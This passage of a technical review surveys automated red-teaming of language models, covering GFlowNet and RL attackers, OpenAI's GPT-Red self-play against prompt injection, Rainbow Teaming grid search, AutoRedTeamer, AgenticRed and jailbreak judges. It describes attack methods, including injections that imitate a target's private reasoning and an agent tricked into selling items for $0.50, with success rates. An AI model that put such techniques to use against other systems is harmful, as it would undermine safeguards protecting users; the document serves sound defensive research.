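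This worked well on targets without safety training, but against Gemma 2B, a small safety-trained model from Google, only 11.57% of prompts succeeded. Lee and colleagues suspected that successes were too rare to guide the attacker, so they added a second stage. From the prompts written during training, they kept those that scored above a threshold for both harm and naturalness. They then went back to the starting model and trained it to imitate these prompts, giving each one equal weight. Success on Gemma 2B rose to 85.16%.

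They then tried 1,024 prompts from each attacker on models it had never seen. The table gives the ASR per prompt, averaged over five runs, for a selection of the models:

| Attacker, trained on Gemma 2B | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 70B | Gemma 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown five known prompts | 18.31% | 8.13% | 20.34% | 24.89% | 25.48% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 98.45% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90.81% |
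| Reinforcement learning with novelty rewards | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 11.57% | 5.15% | 13.21% | 14.74% | 43.64% |
| GFlowNet, then retraining | 85.16% | 27.39% | 52.01% | 67.84% | 66.63% |

The attacker with the highest success rate on Gemma 2B had learned practically a single prompt. That prompt also worked on Mistral 7B but failed on every other model tested, so its attack success rate was either above 90% or zero. With a varied set of prompts, some fail on each new model and the rest still work. In a separate test, 65% of the prompts from an attacker trained on Llama 2 7B succeeded on GPT-4o.

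The zeros in the novelty row are harder to interpret. Hong and colleagues had reported successes on Llama 2, but their judge flagged polite replies. The judge here was Llama Guard, and that difference could explain the zeros. Badly tuned weights could also have caused them.

The first stage took nearly 42 hours and the second about two. The second stage can be repeated for a new target with little compute. The tester rescores the stored prompts on the new model, keeps the ones that work there and retrains the attacker on them. However, the second stage works only if the first has found enough successful prompts to imitate. Against Llama 2, Lee and colleagues collected 9,021 such prompts when they used the GFlowNet for the first stage, but none when they used novelty rewards.

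Zhao and colleagues object that the method relies on 3,003 known attack prompts to start. An attacker that begins with familiar attacks may match their proportions very well without finding unfamiliar ones.

### A comparison from 2026

The learned constant $Z_\theta$ is a weak point, because it stands for a sum over every possible prompt. If the estimate is off, every update is off too, and the attacker can still collapse. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, removed it by comparing prompts in pairs:

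$$L(x_1,x_2) = \left(\log\frac{\pi(x_1)}{\pi(x_2)} - \log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right)^2.$$

If the judge scores one prompt twice as high as another, the loss is zero when the attacker writes the higher-scoring prompt twice as often. The total score over all prompts cancels out in this comparison.

Two filters deal with unreliable scores. One ignores pairs whose scores are nearly equal, since the difference may only reflect randomness in the target's reply or the judge's verdict. The other gives a reward of zero to prompts whose least likely words are too improbable for normal language. Without such a check, the attacker learns to write gibberish, because the judge tends to score gibberish at about 0.2 or 0.3 instead of zero.

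Kwon and colleagues drew 1,024 prompts from each of several attackers. The target was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They also grouped the successful prompts by meaning and counted the groups:

| Attacker | ASR per prompt | Successful prompts (approx.) | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.70% | 939 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning with novelty rewards | 36.75% | 376 | 4 |
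| GFlowNet | 93.75% | 960 | 18 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.36% | 75 | 75 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.55% | 948 | 134 |

Three of the attackers succeed more than 90% of the time, yet one of them has found 3 kinds of prompt and another 134.

Jailbreak-R1 (2025) is an 8-billion-parameter attacker that reasons in writing before it produces a prompt. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning against eight models, with a curriculum ordered by difficulty. In Kwon and colleagues' comparison, its success rate is low, but nearly every success falls in a different group, so more attempts would probably have found more groups. A tester who can make many attempts might reasonably prefer it to an attacker that succeeds 92% of the time but in only three ways. Kwon and colleagues used the published attacker without retraining it on the Qwen target, and they do not treat the comparison as direct.

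The new loss accounts for only part of the improvement over the older GFlowNet. In a separate set of runs, an attacker trained with the old loss and the usual naturalness factor found 14 groups. Replacing that factor with the gibberish filter raised the number to 67, about half of the total gain. Switching to the pairwise loss then raised it to 108, and ignoring near-equal pairs raised it to 121.

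The target was also small and easy to attack. When Kwon and colleagues sent prompts from the same attacker to Gemma 3 4B, the attack success rate fell to 15.04% and the number of groups fell to about 35.

### Choosing the goals first

In all of these methods, one attacker can pursue any kind of failure, so it can end up finding mostly the easy ones. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 OpenAI study by Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, describes a method in which the tester chooses the attacker's goals. A language model first writes a long list of goals, each with an instruction for the attacker and a criterion for the judge. For example, the instruction "suggest a satay sauce" is paired with the criterion "Does this text recommend a sauce made with peanuts?" The attacker earns a reward only for the goal it was assigned.

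For a given goal $g$, the solution of the standard objective becomes

$$\pi^*(x\mid g) \propto \pi_0(x\mid g)\,e^{R_g(x)/\beta}.$$

The probabilities now add up to one for each goal separately, so success with groundnut prompts doesn't make satay prompts less likely. If the tester sets one goal for each of the three kinds of peanut prompt and draws the goals equally often, each kind gets a third of the attempts whatever the value of $\beta$.

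The goals only have to be varied, since turning them into working prompts is the trained attacker's job. One request to a language model can produce 200 of them. Beutel and colleagues also had a model convert an existing collection of human attacks into goals and criteria. For tests of unsafe content, they averaged two scores:

$$R_g(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{criterion}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,R_{\text{moderation}}.$$

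One part of the attacker's reward is the probability that a language model answers yes to the question for that goal, and another comes from OpenAI's general moderation classifier. The attacker gets only part of the reward if the reply is offensive but unrelated to the goal. An additional reward encourages the attacker to keep its prompt close to the example supplied with the goal.

Even when an attacker is given separate goals, its attempts at each goal can still be too similar. Beutel and colleagues noticed that their attacker covered many topics but relied on a few tactics, so they let it make a series of attempts at the same goal. At each step, the attacker sees its earlier attempts and gets rewarded both for succeeding and for differing from them. The measure of difference focuses on style and tactics because the goal already fixes the topic. For example, after setting the satay request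 in a play, the attacker would get a higher reward for hiding it in a shopping list than for writing another play.

They found the resulting attacks highly effective and considerably more varied than those of earlier general-purpose methods. They tested jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a model reads while working for a user, such as a web page, to divert it from the user's request. A general toxicity classifier can't judge these attacks, since the hidden instruction may be as harmless as "urge daily exercise". Giving the judge a question written for each goal solves this problem, but the attacker still can't cover a kind of failure that is missing from the list of goals.

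### Training the attacker and the target together

An attacker trained against a fixed target has little incentive to look beyond the prompts that already work. If the developer trains the target on those prompts, they stop working and the attacker has to find others. SEAS (2024) repeats this cycle for several rounds, updating both models each time. In self-play, the two models learn together in a single training run. OpenAI's researchers count *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) among the closest predecessors of *GPT-Red*, their July 2026 attacker, and say they improve on it mainly in scale.

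Most of GPT-Red's training concerns prompt injection. Each round starts with an ordinary task for an AI agent, such as searching the web or repairing code, and a forbidden outcome, such as sending private data to an outside server. The attacker may change only a limited part of what the agent reads, for example one search result. It writes an attack, tries it on the target, reads the result and revises the attack. When it submits a final version, automated checks reject any attack that breaks the rules. The target then continues its task with the attack in place.

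If the forbidden outcome occurs, the attacker earns the reward. The target earns its own reward for resisting the attack and completing the original task, so it can't do well by refusing the task. Both models then update, and the next round begins.

In smaller controlled runs, the attacker's success rate repeatedly rose when it found a new strategy and fell as the target learned to resist that strategy. Targets trained this way were more robust than targets trained against a fixed attacker, even one that could also test and revise its attacks.

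In early runs with only one target, the attacker again showed mode collapse, often settling on a narrow class of strategies. OpenAI's researchers then used several targets that were robust to different attacks, so that no single strategy worked on all of them and the attacker had to probe each one for its own weaknesses. Attacks found against one of nine targets did not always work on the other eight, which is good evidence of variety across targets. *GPT-Red* relies on the researchers' reading of the attacks as evidence of variety against one target in one scenario.

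The full system started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* announcement, the system broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest, compared with 13% for human attackers. These scenarios were not part of its training. However, GPT-Red could test its attacks on the target before submitting them. GPT-5.5 without the attacker training roughly matched the human attackers when it lacked this access and did much better when it had it.

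OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the live agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. In another test, GPT-Red attacked a coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios. It did about as well as GPT-5.5 without attacker training on the easier scenarios and kept making progress on the harder ones, where GPT-5.5 stalled.

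### Do hardened targets resist new attacks?

OpenAI built GPT-Red to make its models more robust, and used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6. A target trained this way might only have learned to recognise the kinds of attack that one attacker typically produces.

Experiments on small models suggest that a model's robustness to unfamiliar attacks depends on how varied its training attacks were. Lee and colleagues trained six versions of Gemma 2B, each to refuse prompts from a different attacker. The version trained on prompts from their two-stage GFlowNet was the most robust to prompts from the other reinforcement learning methods. None of the other five withstood the GFlowNet prompts. The GFlowNet-trained version's scores on six general tests barely changed, so it hadn't become robust by losing its abilities.

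Kwon and colleagues found the same asymmetry. After they trained the Qwen target to refuse the older GFlowNet's attacks, 22.53% of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks still succeeded. When they trained it to refuse Stable-GFlowNet's attacks, the success rate was 0.03% for the older GFlowNet and 0.55% for Jailbreak-R1. Training on Jailbreak-R1's prompts gave much less protection, and 56.25% of Stable-GFlowNet's attacks still succeeded.

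For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's researchers held back several kinds of attack from training. They trained the model on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept back one dataset from each domain and the whole domain of agentic coding. The main results, from the *GPT-Red* paper and the *GPT-Red* announcement, are:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | What was new compared with training | Result |
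|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | Test environments | 0.05% succeeded |
| GPT-Red attacking afresh in the contest scenarios | Scenarios | Under 4% succeeded |
| GPT-Red's stronger attacks, unused datasets and agentic coding | Strength, dataset or domain | Between just over 50% and 89% resisted |
| Attacks that people wrote for the contest | Attackers and scenarios | None succeeded |

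A direct prompt injection is an attack in the user's own message that is meant to override the instructions of the company running the system. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a type that imitates the target's private reasoning, so that the target mistakes the attacker's text for its own conclusions. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.1 is a useful baseline because OpenAI had used predecessors of GPT-Red to train the models between these two.

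GPT-5.6 has clearly learned more than a list of known attacks, since it resists attacks by people and attacks in a domain it never trained on. But the 0.05% figure overstates this resistance, because close to half of the attacks in the hardest held-out set may still succeed. Some of those apparent failures are grading errors, which OpenAI acknowledges keep any model from a perfect score on some tests.

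The perfect result against human attacks is also limited evidence of robustness, because people wrote those attacks for earlier models and nobody revised them after they failed against GPT-5.6. GPT-Red did adapt its attacks to GPT-5.6, but GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's methods, and GPT-Red had trained only against targets up to GPT-5.5. A more demanding test would train a new attacker against GPT-5.6. OpenAI expects each more robust model to help it train a stronger attacker, and its *GPT-Red* announcement acknowledges that continued self-play has found new attacks that break existing models.

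OpenAI's researchers checked separately for excessive refusals and found that the model's normal abilities were unaffected. However, they measured robustness almost entirely against prompt injection. GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, attacks spread over several turns and attacks hidden in images.

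## How does evolutionary search build a varied set without training the attacker?

Evolutionary search improves a collection of prompts without changing the attacker's parameters. A program picks a stored prompt, has an ordinary language model rewrite it, tries the new version on the target and keeps it if it works better. After thousands of rounds, the collection can lose variety as rewrites of one very successful prompt replace the others, a problem that can also occur with reinforcement learning. Quality-diversity search avoids this by comparing each prompt only with prompts of the same kind.

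### How Rainbow Teaming fills a grid

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, brought this kind of search to red-teaming. They adapted MAP-Elites, a 2015 algorithm by Mouret and Clune that stores its solutions in a grid, the archive. Each prompt $x$ has a quality $f(x)$ and a descriptor $d(x)$, which determines its cell. For every cell $z$, the search looks for

$$x_z = \arg\max_{x:\; d(x)=z} f(x).$$

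MAP-Elites picks a stored solution at random, alters it, and determines which cell the altered version belongs in. It stores the altered version in that cell if the cell is empty or if the altered version scores higher than the solution already there.

Rainbow Teaming stores prompts in a grid whose rows are risk categories, such as fraud, and whose columns are attack styles, such as role play. At each step, the program draws a stored prompt at random and chooses a different cell to fill. The attacker, an off-the-shelf model, rewrites the prompt once to fit the new risk category and once to fit the new style. If the result is too close in wording to the original, the program discards it. Otherwise, the target answers it, and the judge compares this reply with the reply to the prompt already in that cell. The program keeps the prompt that drew the more harmful reply.

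The choice of cell favours those where little has worked so far. If $F(z)$ is the score of the current holder's reply according to Llama Guard, then

$$\Pr(z) \propto e^{-F(z)/t}, \qquad t = 0.1.$$

The published pseudocode lacks the minus sign, but according to the text, the choice favours low scores. Perez and colleagues used the same formula without the minus sign to go back to questions that had worked. Rainbow Teaming adds the sign so that the search moves on to cells where nothing has worked.

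Suppose a tester runs this on the cooking assistant, with two kinds of dish and two styles. At the start, the cell for sauces and role play holds a prompt that works. The cell for desserts in a historical setting is empty, and the other two hold prompts that the assistant answers safely. Three steps might go like this:

| Step | Stored prompt | Cell to fill | Reply to the rewritten prompt | Reply to the current holder | Outcome |
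|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sauce, role play | Dessert, role play | Recommends peanut brittle | Recommends fruit salad | New prompt replaces the holder |
| 2 | Dessert, role play | Dessert, historical | Recommends honey cake | None (empty cell) | New prompt takes the cell |
| 3 | Dessert, historical | Sauce, historical | Recommends groundnut sauce | Declines to discuss peanuts | New prompt replaces the holder |

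The prompt stored in step 2 failed, but it was the starting point for the successful prompt in step 3. Three of the four stored prompts now succeed, so the archive's ASR is 75%. The judge only decides which of two replies is worse, so an archive can be full even if every prompt in it failed.

### What the search found

Samvelyan and colleagues used ten risk categories, ten attack styles and 2,000 iterations, with Llama 2 70B as both attacker and judge. They then tested the 100 stored prompts using two classifiers that played no part in the comparisons. GPT-4 classified about 92% of the prompts as successful against Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The figure was 90% or higher for Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

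Like the ASR of Diao and colleagues' Hard set, these figures describe only the prompts that the search kept. Each iteration handled a batch of at least 16 prompts, so a run generated at least 32,000 candidates and kept 100. A 92% success rate means the search found a working prompt for nearly every cell. A run took 14,000 batched model calls and about two days on a large cluster.

Giving Llama 2 7B a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that stressed safety lowered the ASR, as judged by GPT-4, from 92% to 51%. Meta had already dropped that system prompt because it made the model refuse too many harmless questions.

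To test whether old prompts help in finding new ones, Samvelyan and colleagues tried one version that wrote every prompt from scratch and another that rewrote prompts only within their own cells. Both had lower success rates than the full method. In a search for trivia questions the target gets wrong, reusing stored questions filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% when the attacker wrote each question from scratch.

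The method was much less successful at getting answers to specific requests. The researchers wrote 1,000 prompts for the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, a public list, and counted a prompt as successful if any of four replies was harmful. According to Llama Guard, 66 prompts succeeded, covering 41 requests, but according to the benchmark's own classifier, only 8 did, covering 7. PAIR, an attack that repeatedly revises a single prompt for one request, did worse with the same attacker model. Of its 2,000 prompts, 14 succeeded according to Llama Guard and 1 according to the benchmark's classifier.

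The archives also transferred to other models, with very uneven results. The table gives the ASR per prompt according to Llama Guard, again with four tries:

| Prompts found on | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 95% | 57% | 64% | 67% | 48% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 90% | 82% | 75% | 66% |
| Mistral 7B | 1% | 10% | 96% | 65% | 12% |
| Vicuna 7B | 3% | 16% | 93% | 93% | 41% |

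Prompts found on the two Llama models, which were harder to attack, worked fairly well on every model tested, while prompts found on Mistral 7B hardly worked on either Llama model. A tester who needs a cheap surrogate model should therefore choose one with strong safety training, even though the search will take longer.

### Training the target on the archive

Samvelyan and colleagues also tested whether training on the prompts could make a model safer. They ran the search 15 times against Llama 2 7B, which gave 1,500 prompts, and trained the model to refuse the prompts from 12 of the runs. On the 300 prompts from the other three runs, the ASR as judged by GPT-4 fell from 92% to 0.3%. PAIR's success rate on JailbreakBench fell from 14% to 0%. The model's scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge dropped by less than one percentage point.

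They then ran the whole search again, this time against the retrained model. After 2,000 iterations, 39% of the archive succeeded.

The 300 held-out prompts came from searches against the old model, while the new search could adapt to the retrained model. The 39% figure is therefore more useful to a developer who expects attackers to adapt, and it is still less than half of the original 92%. Samvelyan and colleagues ran only one round of search and training, but they expected further rounds to lower the figure.

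### Comparing replies or scoring them

Each comparison by the judge takes several model calls, whereas a numerical score would take one. The judge has to compare the two replies in both orders, because the order tends to affect which reply a language model picks.

Samvelyan and colleagues tried replacing the comparison with Llama Guard's probability that a reply is unsafe. The resulting archive had a higher ASR when Llama Guard judged the replies but a lower one when GPT-4 did, which suggests that the search was selecting prompts whose replies Llama Guard wrongly rated unsafe. The scores also soon reached their maximum of 1, after which the program could not identify better prompts and the archive almost stopped changing, whereas the archive built with comparisons kept improving.

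Later variants went back to scores, mostly for speed. In *Ferret* (2024), Pala, Toh and colleagues had the attacker write several new versions at each step and ranked them with a scoring model. A reward model, the kind that scores replies in RLHF, gave the best results. Pala and colleagues report that Ferret achieved an ASR of 95%, which is 46% above Rainbow Teaming, and reached 90% in 15.2% less time.

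*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) keeps every prompt whose score exceeds 0.6, so a cell can hold any number of prompts, whereas Rainbow Teaming keeps at most one per cell. Against Ministral 8B, RainbowPlus collected an average of 10,418 prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, 70% to 76% of its prompts succeeded, depending on the set of starting prompts, compared with 36% to 47% for Rainbow Teaming.

This improvement is hard to interpret. A small version of Llama Guard 3 scored prompts during the search, and a larger version measured the final ASR. If the two share weaknesses, the search could have exploited them in the way Samvelyan and colleagues observed, and the final measurement wouldn't detect it. Dang and colleagues also changed the storage and the scoring together, so the comparison can't show which change helped. They found about as much variety as in Rainbow Teaming, but they measured it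 with only one prompt per cell, so the result gives little information about how much the 10,418 prompts differ from one another.

*Ruby Teaming*, by Toh and colleagues (2024), adds a memory to the grid as a third dimension to give the attacker cues for its next rewrite. Its attack success rate was 74%, which is 20% higher than Rainbow Teaming's, and its prompts were spread slightly more evenly.

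These gains are all measured against reimplementations of Rainbow Teaming, which seem weaker than the original. Samvelyan and colleagues withheld the instructions they gave the attacker, to prevent misuse, so other researchers had to write their own. The version that Dang and colleagues tested used a 3-billion-parameter attacker for 1,000 iterations, and its attacks on Gemma 2 9B succeeded only 3% to 14% of the time. The original used a 70-billion-parameter attacker for 2,000 iterations. A stronger attacker might have closed part of the gap without any change to the algorithm.

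### Variety only along the chosen axes

People choose the rows and columns before the search starts, so a full grid shows variety only in those respects. For example, every prompt in the peanut grid might use the word "groundnut". The tester would see a success for every dish and style, even though the assistant's only weakness was that word.

Samvelyan and colleagues saw something close to this when they removed the filter that discards rewrites too similar to the original. The ASR rose from 92% to 99%, but the prompts' average overlap in wording, on a scale from 0 to 1, also rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had copied its most effective prompts into many cells with few changes. Even with the filter, the program compares a new prompt only with the one it came from, so two cells can still contain nearly the same prompt.

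The labels can also be wrong. Rainbow Teaming stores each prompt in the cell that the attacker was aiming for without checking whether it belongs there. Llama Guard later checked whether each reply matched its risk category, but nothing checked the attack styles. If the attacker ignores an instruction to use slang, the slang column fills with prompts that contain no slang.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, had models assign the labels after the fact. Their grid has 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, so 154 cells. Llama Guard 3 identifies the risk category from the prompt and reply, and GPT-4.1 identifies the style. They ran several methods on this grid and counted the cells that contained at least one prompt, whether or not it succeeded:

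| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Ruby Teaming | 58% | 82% | 54% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| GFlowNet | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96% | 98% | 98% |

With independent labels, Rainbow Teaming left a third or more of the grid empty. Ruby Teaming did better on all three targets, which is some outside evidence that its memory helps, although its results on Qwen2.5 varied widely between runs.

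The method in the last row brings training back. It uses four small attackers and divides the attack styles among them. The program gives an attacker a cell, and the reward is

$$R_{c,s}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\,p(c \mid x,y)\; p(s \mid x)\; r(x,y)\,\big],$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the probability that the reply is unsafe, and the other two factors are the probabilities that the prompt belongs to risk category $c$ and style $s$. An attacker that ignores its assigned style therefore earns almost nothing, however harmful the reply. Telling the attacker which cell to aim for helped even before reinforcement learning. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the share of filled cells from 60% to 75%.

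On the same target, the final system's average score per filled cell was about 0.69, compared with 0.70 for the GFlowNet, so its gain there came entirely from filling more cells. When Wang and colleagues had a different model relabel the styles, the totals fell slightly, but the method stayed ahead of both the GFlowNet and ordinary reinforcement learning. This makes it less likely that the attackers had merely learned how GPT-4.1 labels styles. It doesn't show that these 154 cells are the right ones, and the researchers left other taxonomies to future work.

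Other papers vary attacks along different axes. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* sorts attacks by strategy and by the encoding that disguises the text, without an axis for the kind of harm. It can show that GPT-4o-mini is vulnerable to hypothetical framing, but not which harms are easiest to elicit. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) has the attacker rewrite prompts from the point of view of security experts or ordinary users, a difference that a grid of risks and styles leaves out. But each added axis multiplies the number of cells the search has to fill. Adding ten personas would expand Rainbow Teaming's grid from 100 cells to 1,000.

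### Adding attacks from the literature

A fixed list of ten attack styles also becomes outdated as researchers publish new jailbreaks. AutoRedTeamer, a system by Zhou and colleagues, adds methods from recent papers to its attack library. One agent searches an academic database for work from the past year and rates each method for novelty and reported success. It turns promising methods into code and tests them on part of HarmBench, a standard list of harmful requests. If an attack succeeds less than 30% of the time, the agent revises it before adding it to the library. The library started with four human-designed attacks, including PAIR, and the agent added eight.

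A second agent uses the library. For each request, it looks up similar past cases and picks an attack based on how often each attack or combination has worked and how many model calls it needed. If the attack fails, the agent can apply another on top of it.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 240 HarmBench requests. The table gives the ASR per request, with the number of model calls needed for each request and for one-off preparation:

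| Method | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral 8x7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Calls per request | Preparation calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 18% | 16% | 71% | 0% | 4 | 6,000 |
| PAIR | 60% | 53% | 81% | 4% | 25–27 | None |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67% | 76% | 96% | 2% | 3–258 | 60,000 |
| AutoRedTeamer | 82% | 69% | 96% | 28% | 9–16 | 82 |

AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds its own library of strategies by trial and error, did better on GPT-4o but needed far more preparation. The largest relative gain was on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where the other methods in the table almost always failed.

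Reading the literature accounts for only part of this. AutoRedTeamer succeeded on 75% of requests for Llama 3.1 70B with just the four original attacks, and on 78% with only the attacks it had found itself. PAIR alone succeeded on 60%, and the best of the other original attacks that the researchers tested separately succeeded on 63%. Choosing and combining attacks therefore seems to have helped more than adding new ones, which raised the success rate from 75% to 82%.

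AutoRedTeamer can also start from the name of a risk and write its own requests. Zhou and colleagues ran it on all 314 categories of AIR, a detailed taxonomy of AI risks. Against Llama 3 8B, its ASR was 90%, compared with 21% for a benchmark of human-curated prompts for the same categories. People still chose the categories, but the 314 cover risks more completely than Rainbow Teaming's ten.

### Evolving the whole red-teaming system

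*AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) applies evolutionary search to the program that does the attacking. Its archive holds complete red-teaming systems written as code, each with its ASR. The archive starts with two designs. Both revise a prompt after each failure, and the second also ranks and refines its attack plans by how close the judge came to counting each attempt as a success.

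In each generation, GPT-5 reads the archive and writes three new systems. Each one attacks 16 HarmBench requests, and GPT-5 uses any error messages to fix its code. The best of the three then attacks 50 requests and joins the archive. The systems also share a record of failed prompts so they don't try them again. A run of ten generations took five days and cost $500 to $1,000, almost all of it for computing hardware.

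The best systems succeeded on 96% of requests against Llama 2 7B, 98% against Llama 3 8B and 100% against Qwen3 8B. The stronger of the two starting designs succeeded on about 50% against Llama 2 7B. These figures come from HarmBench's yes-or-no judge, which also guided the search. On StrongREJECT, a judge that grades replies from 0 to 1, the average scores were 0.58, 0.59 and 0.85 in the same order, so many of the two Llama models' replies that counted as successes were probably only partly useful to an attacker.

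Yuan and colleagues then ran two of the evolved systems, unchanged, against commercial models that had played no part in the search. The table gives the ASR per request and the average number of queries for each success:

| Target | System evolved on Llama 2 7B | Queries per success | System evolved on Qwen3 8B | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 46 | 96% | 20 |
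| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 94 | 70% | 52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 221 | 44% | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 957 | 54% | 55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48% | 736 | 44% | 53 |

Unlike Rainbow Teaming, which transfers finished prompts, this approach transfers a search procedure that tries new prompts on each target until the judge classifies one as successful. The 100% for GPT-5.1 means the system eventually found a working prompt for every request, after an average of 94 queries. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the system evolved on Llama 2 7B needed about 14 times as many queries as the other system, and its success rate was four percentage points higher.

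The search depended heavily on the starting design people gave it and on the model used as the designer. Without the stronger starting design, the systems stopped improving after the second generation, even though GPT-5 had the same tools. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 as the designer, the systems barely improved on the starting designs. Limiting the designer to one candidate per generation mattered less, lowering the best score by 6%.

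The designs also became repetitive, which is mode collapse among programs instead of prompts. In the run against Llama 2 7B, all ten generations used attack templates and also combined and mutated prompts, and eight suppressed typical refusal phrases. GPT-5 had probably learned these techniques from published research, and the main search did not reward systems for being different.

In a separate experiment, Yuan and colleagues therefore rewarded systems for successful prompts that differed in meaning from earlier successes. The collected prompts became steadily more varied over the generations. This version has no grid, so nobody has to choose categories in advance, but developers can't use it to see which kinds of failure are still missing.

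## When does a reply count as a failure, and how far can the judge be trusted?

In the JailbreakBench test of Rainbow Teaming, Llama Guard counted far more successes than the benchmark's own classifier. Two judges can disagree because one has made a mistake or because they define failure differently.

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) count a reply as a failure if the target clearly tries to do what the request asks. Code that doesn't run and harmful answers with warnings attached both count. They chose this rule to separate the target's safety training from its ability. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) score a reply by how useful it would be to someone with a harmful goal. If the canteen assistant writes a recipe for peanut brittle that would never set, it fails by the first definition but hardly at all by the second. The first definition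 suits a developer checking whether safety training held, and the second suits one estimating how much harm a jailbreak could do.

### Kinds of judge and their agreement with people

The simplest judge is a short program that searches each reply for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts any reply without one as a successful attack. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested a list of 31 such phrases on 200 replies that two people had labelled. When the program flagged a reply as a refusal, it was right 93.0% of the time, but it missed 41 of the 94 refusals and would have counted them as successful attacks.

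Phrase matching also counts nonsense as success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated 50 harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three small models. The ASR per request was 96.0% with phrase matching, but 2.7% when a language model graded the replies for useful content. The researchers read one model's 50 final replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

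To train a classifier to judge replies, Mazeika and colleagues first had people label about 600 replies and adjusted GPT-4's instructions until its verdicts agreed well with theirs. They then trained a smaller model, Llama 2 13B, to copy GPT-4. In each of 15 rounds, GPT-4 and the smaller model judged 10,000 to 15,000 new replies, and the researchers added those on which the two models disagreed to the training data. The final classifier agreed with people on 93.2% of the labelled replies, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4 using instructions from an earlier study and 69.9% for phrase matching. The 93.2% may be slightly too high, because the researchers had tuned GPT-4's instructions on the same replies.

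Llama Guard agreed with people on only 66.9% of the replies, and was right on only 50.8% of a separate set in which replies begin with a refusal and then comply. Inan, Upasani and colleagues built it to sort text into broad categories of harm (*Llama Guard*, 2023), whereas the HarmBench classifier checks whether a reply fulfils one particular request. A later version, Llama Guard 3, appears to do much better. It agreed with the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 replies in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026).

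Rubric graders are general language models with written scoring instructions. The StrongREJECT rubric asks whether the target refused ($r = 1$ if so, otherwise 0) and how specific and convincing the reply is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling those two ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score} = (1-r)\cdot\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}.$$

A reply rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores $(0.75+0.5)/2 = 0.625$. A reply that agrees to help but offers nothing scores 0, the same as a refusal.

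Souly and colleagues compared several judges with the median rating of five people on 1,361 replies, also on a scale from 0 to 1. They also checked whether each judge ranked the jailbreaks in the same order as people did:

| Judge | Average overestimate | Average error | Correlation with the human ranking of jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 0.484 | 0.580 | −0.394 |
| Grading instructions from PAIR | 0.152 | 0.205 | 0.249 |
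| OpenAI's moderation classifier | −0.161 | 0.197 | −0.103 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.013 | 0.090 | 0.819 |
| StrongREJECT rubric with GPT-4o-mini | 0.012 | 0.077 | 0.846 |

The negative correlation in the first row means that phrase matching tended to give higher ranks to the jailbreaks that people found least effective.

A rubric's accuracy depends on the model that applies it. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports that three open models had average errors of 0.240 to 0.389 when they applied the StrongREJECT rubric to human-labelled StrongREJECT replies. The paper's own judge, which tests whether a reply answers the request, had errors of 0.136 to 0.154 on the same replies. On HarmBench replies, the judge's F1 score ranged from 0.54 to 0.79 depending on the model, while phrase matching reached 0.74. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), GPT-4o with a rubric agreed with a human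 annotator on 86.0% of 400 replies. The researchers had a Claude model rescore GPT-4.1's replies, in case GPT-4o was lenient towards a model from the same developer.

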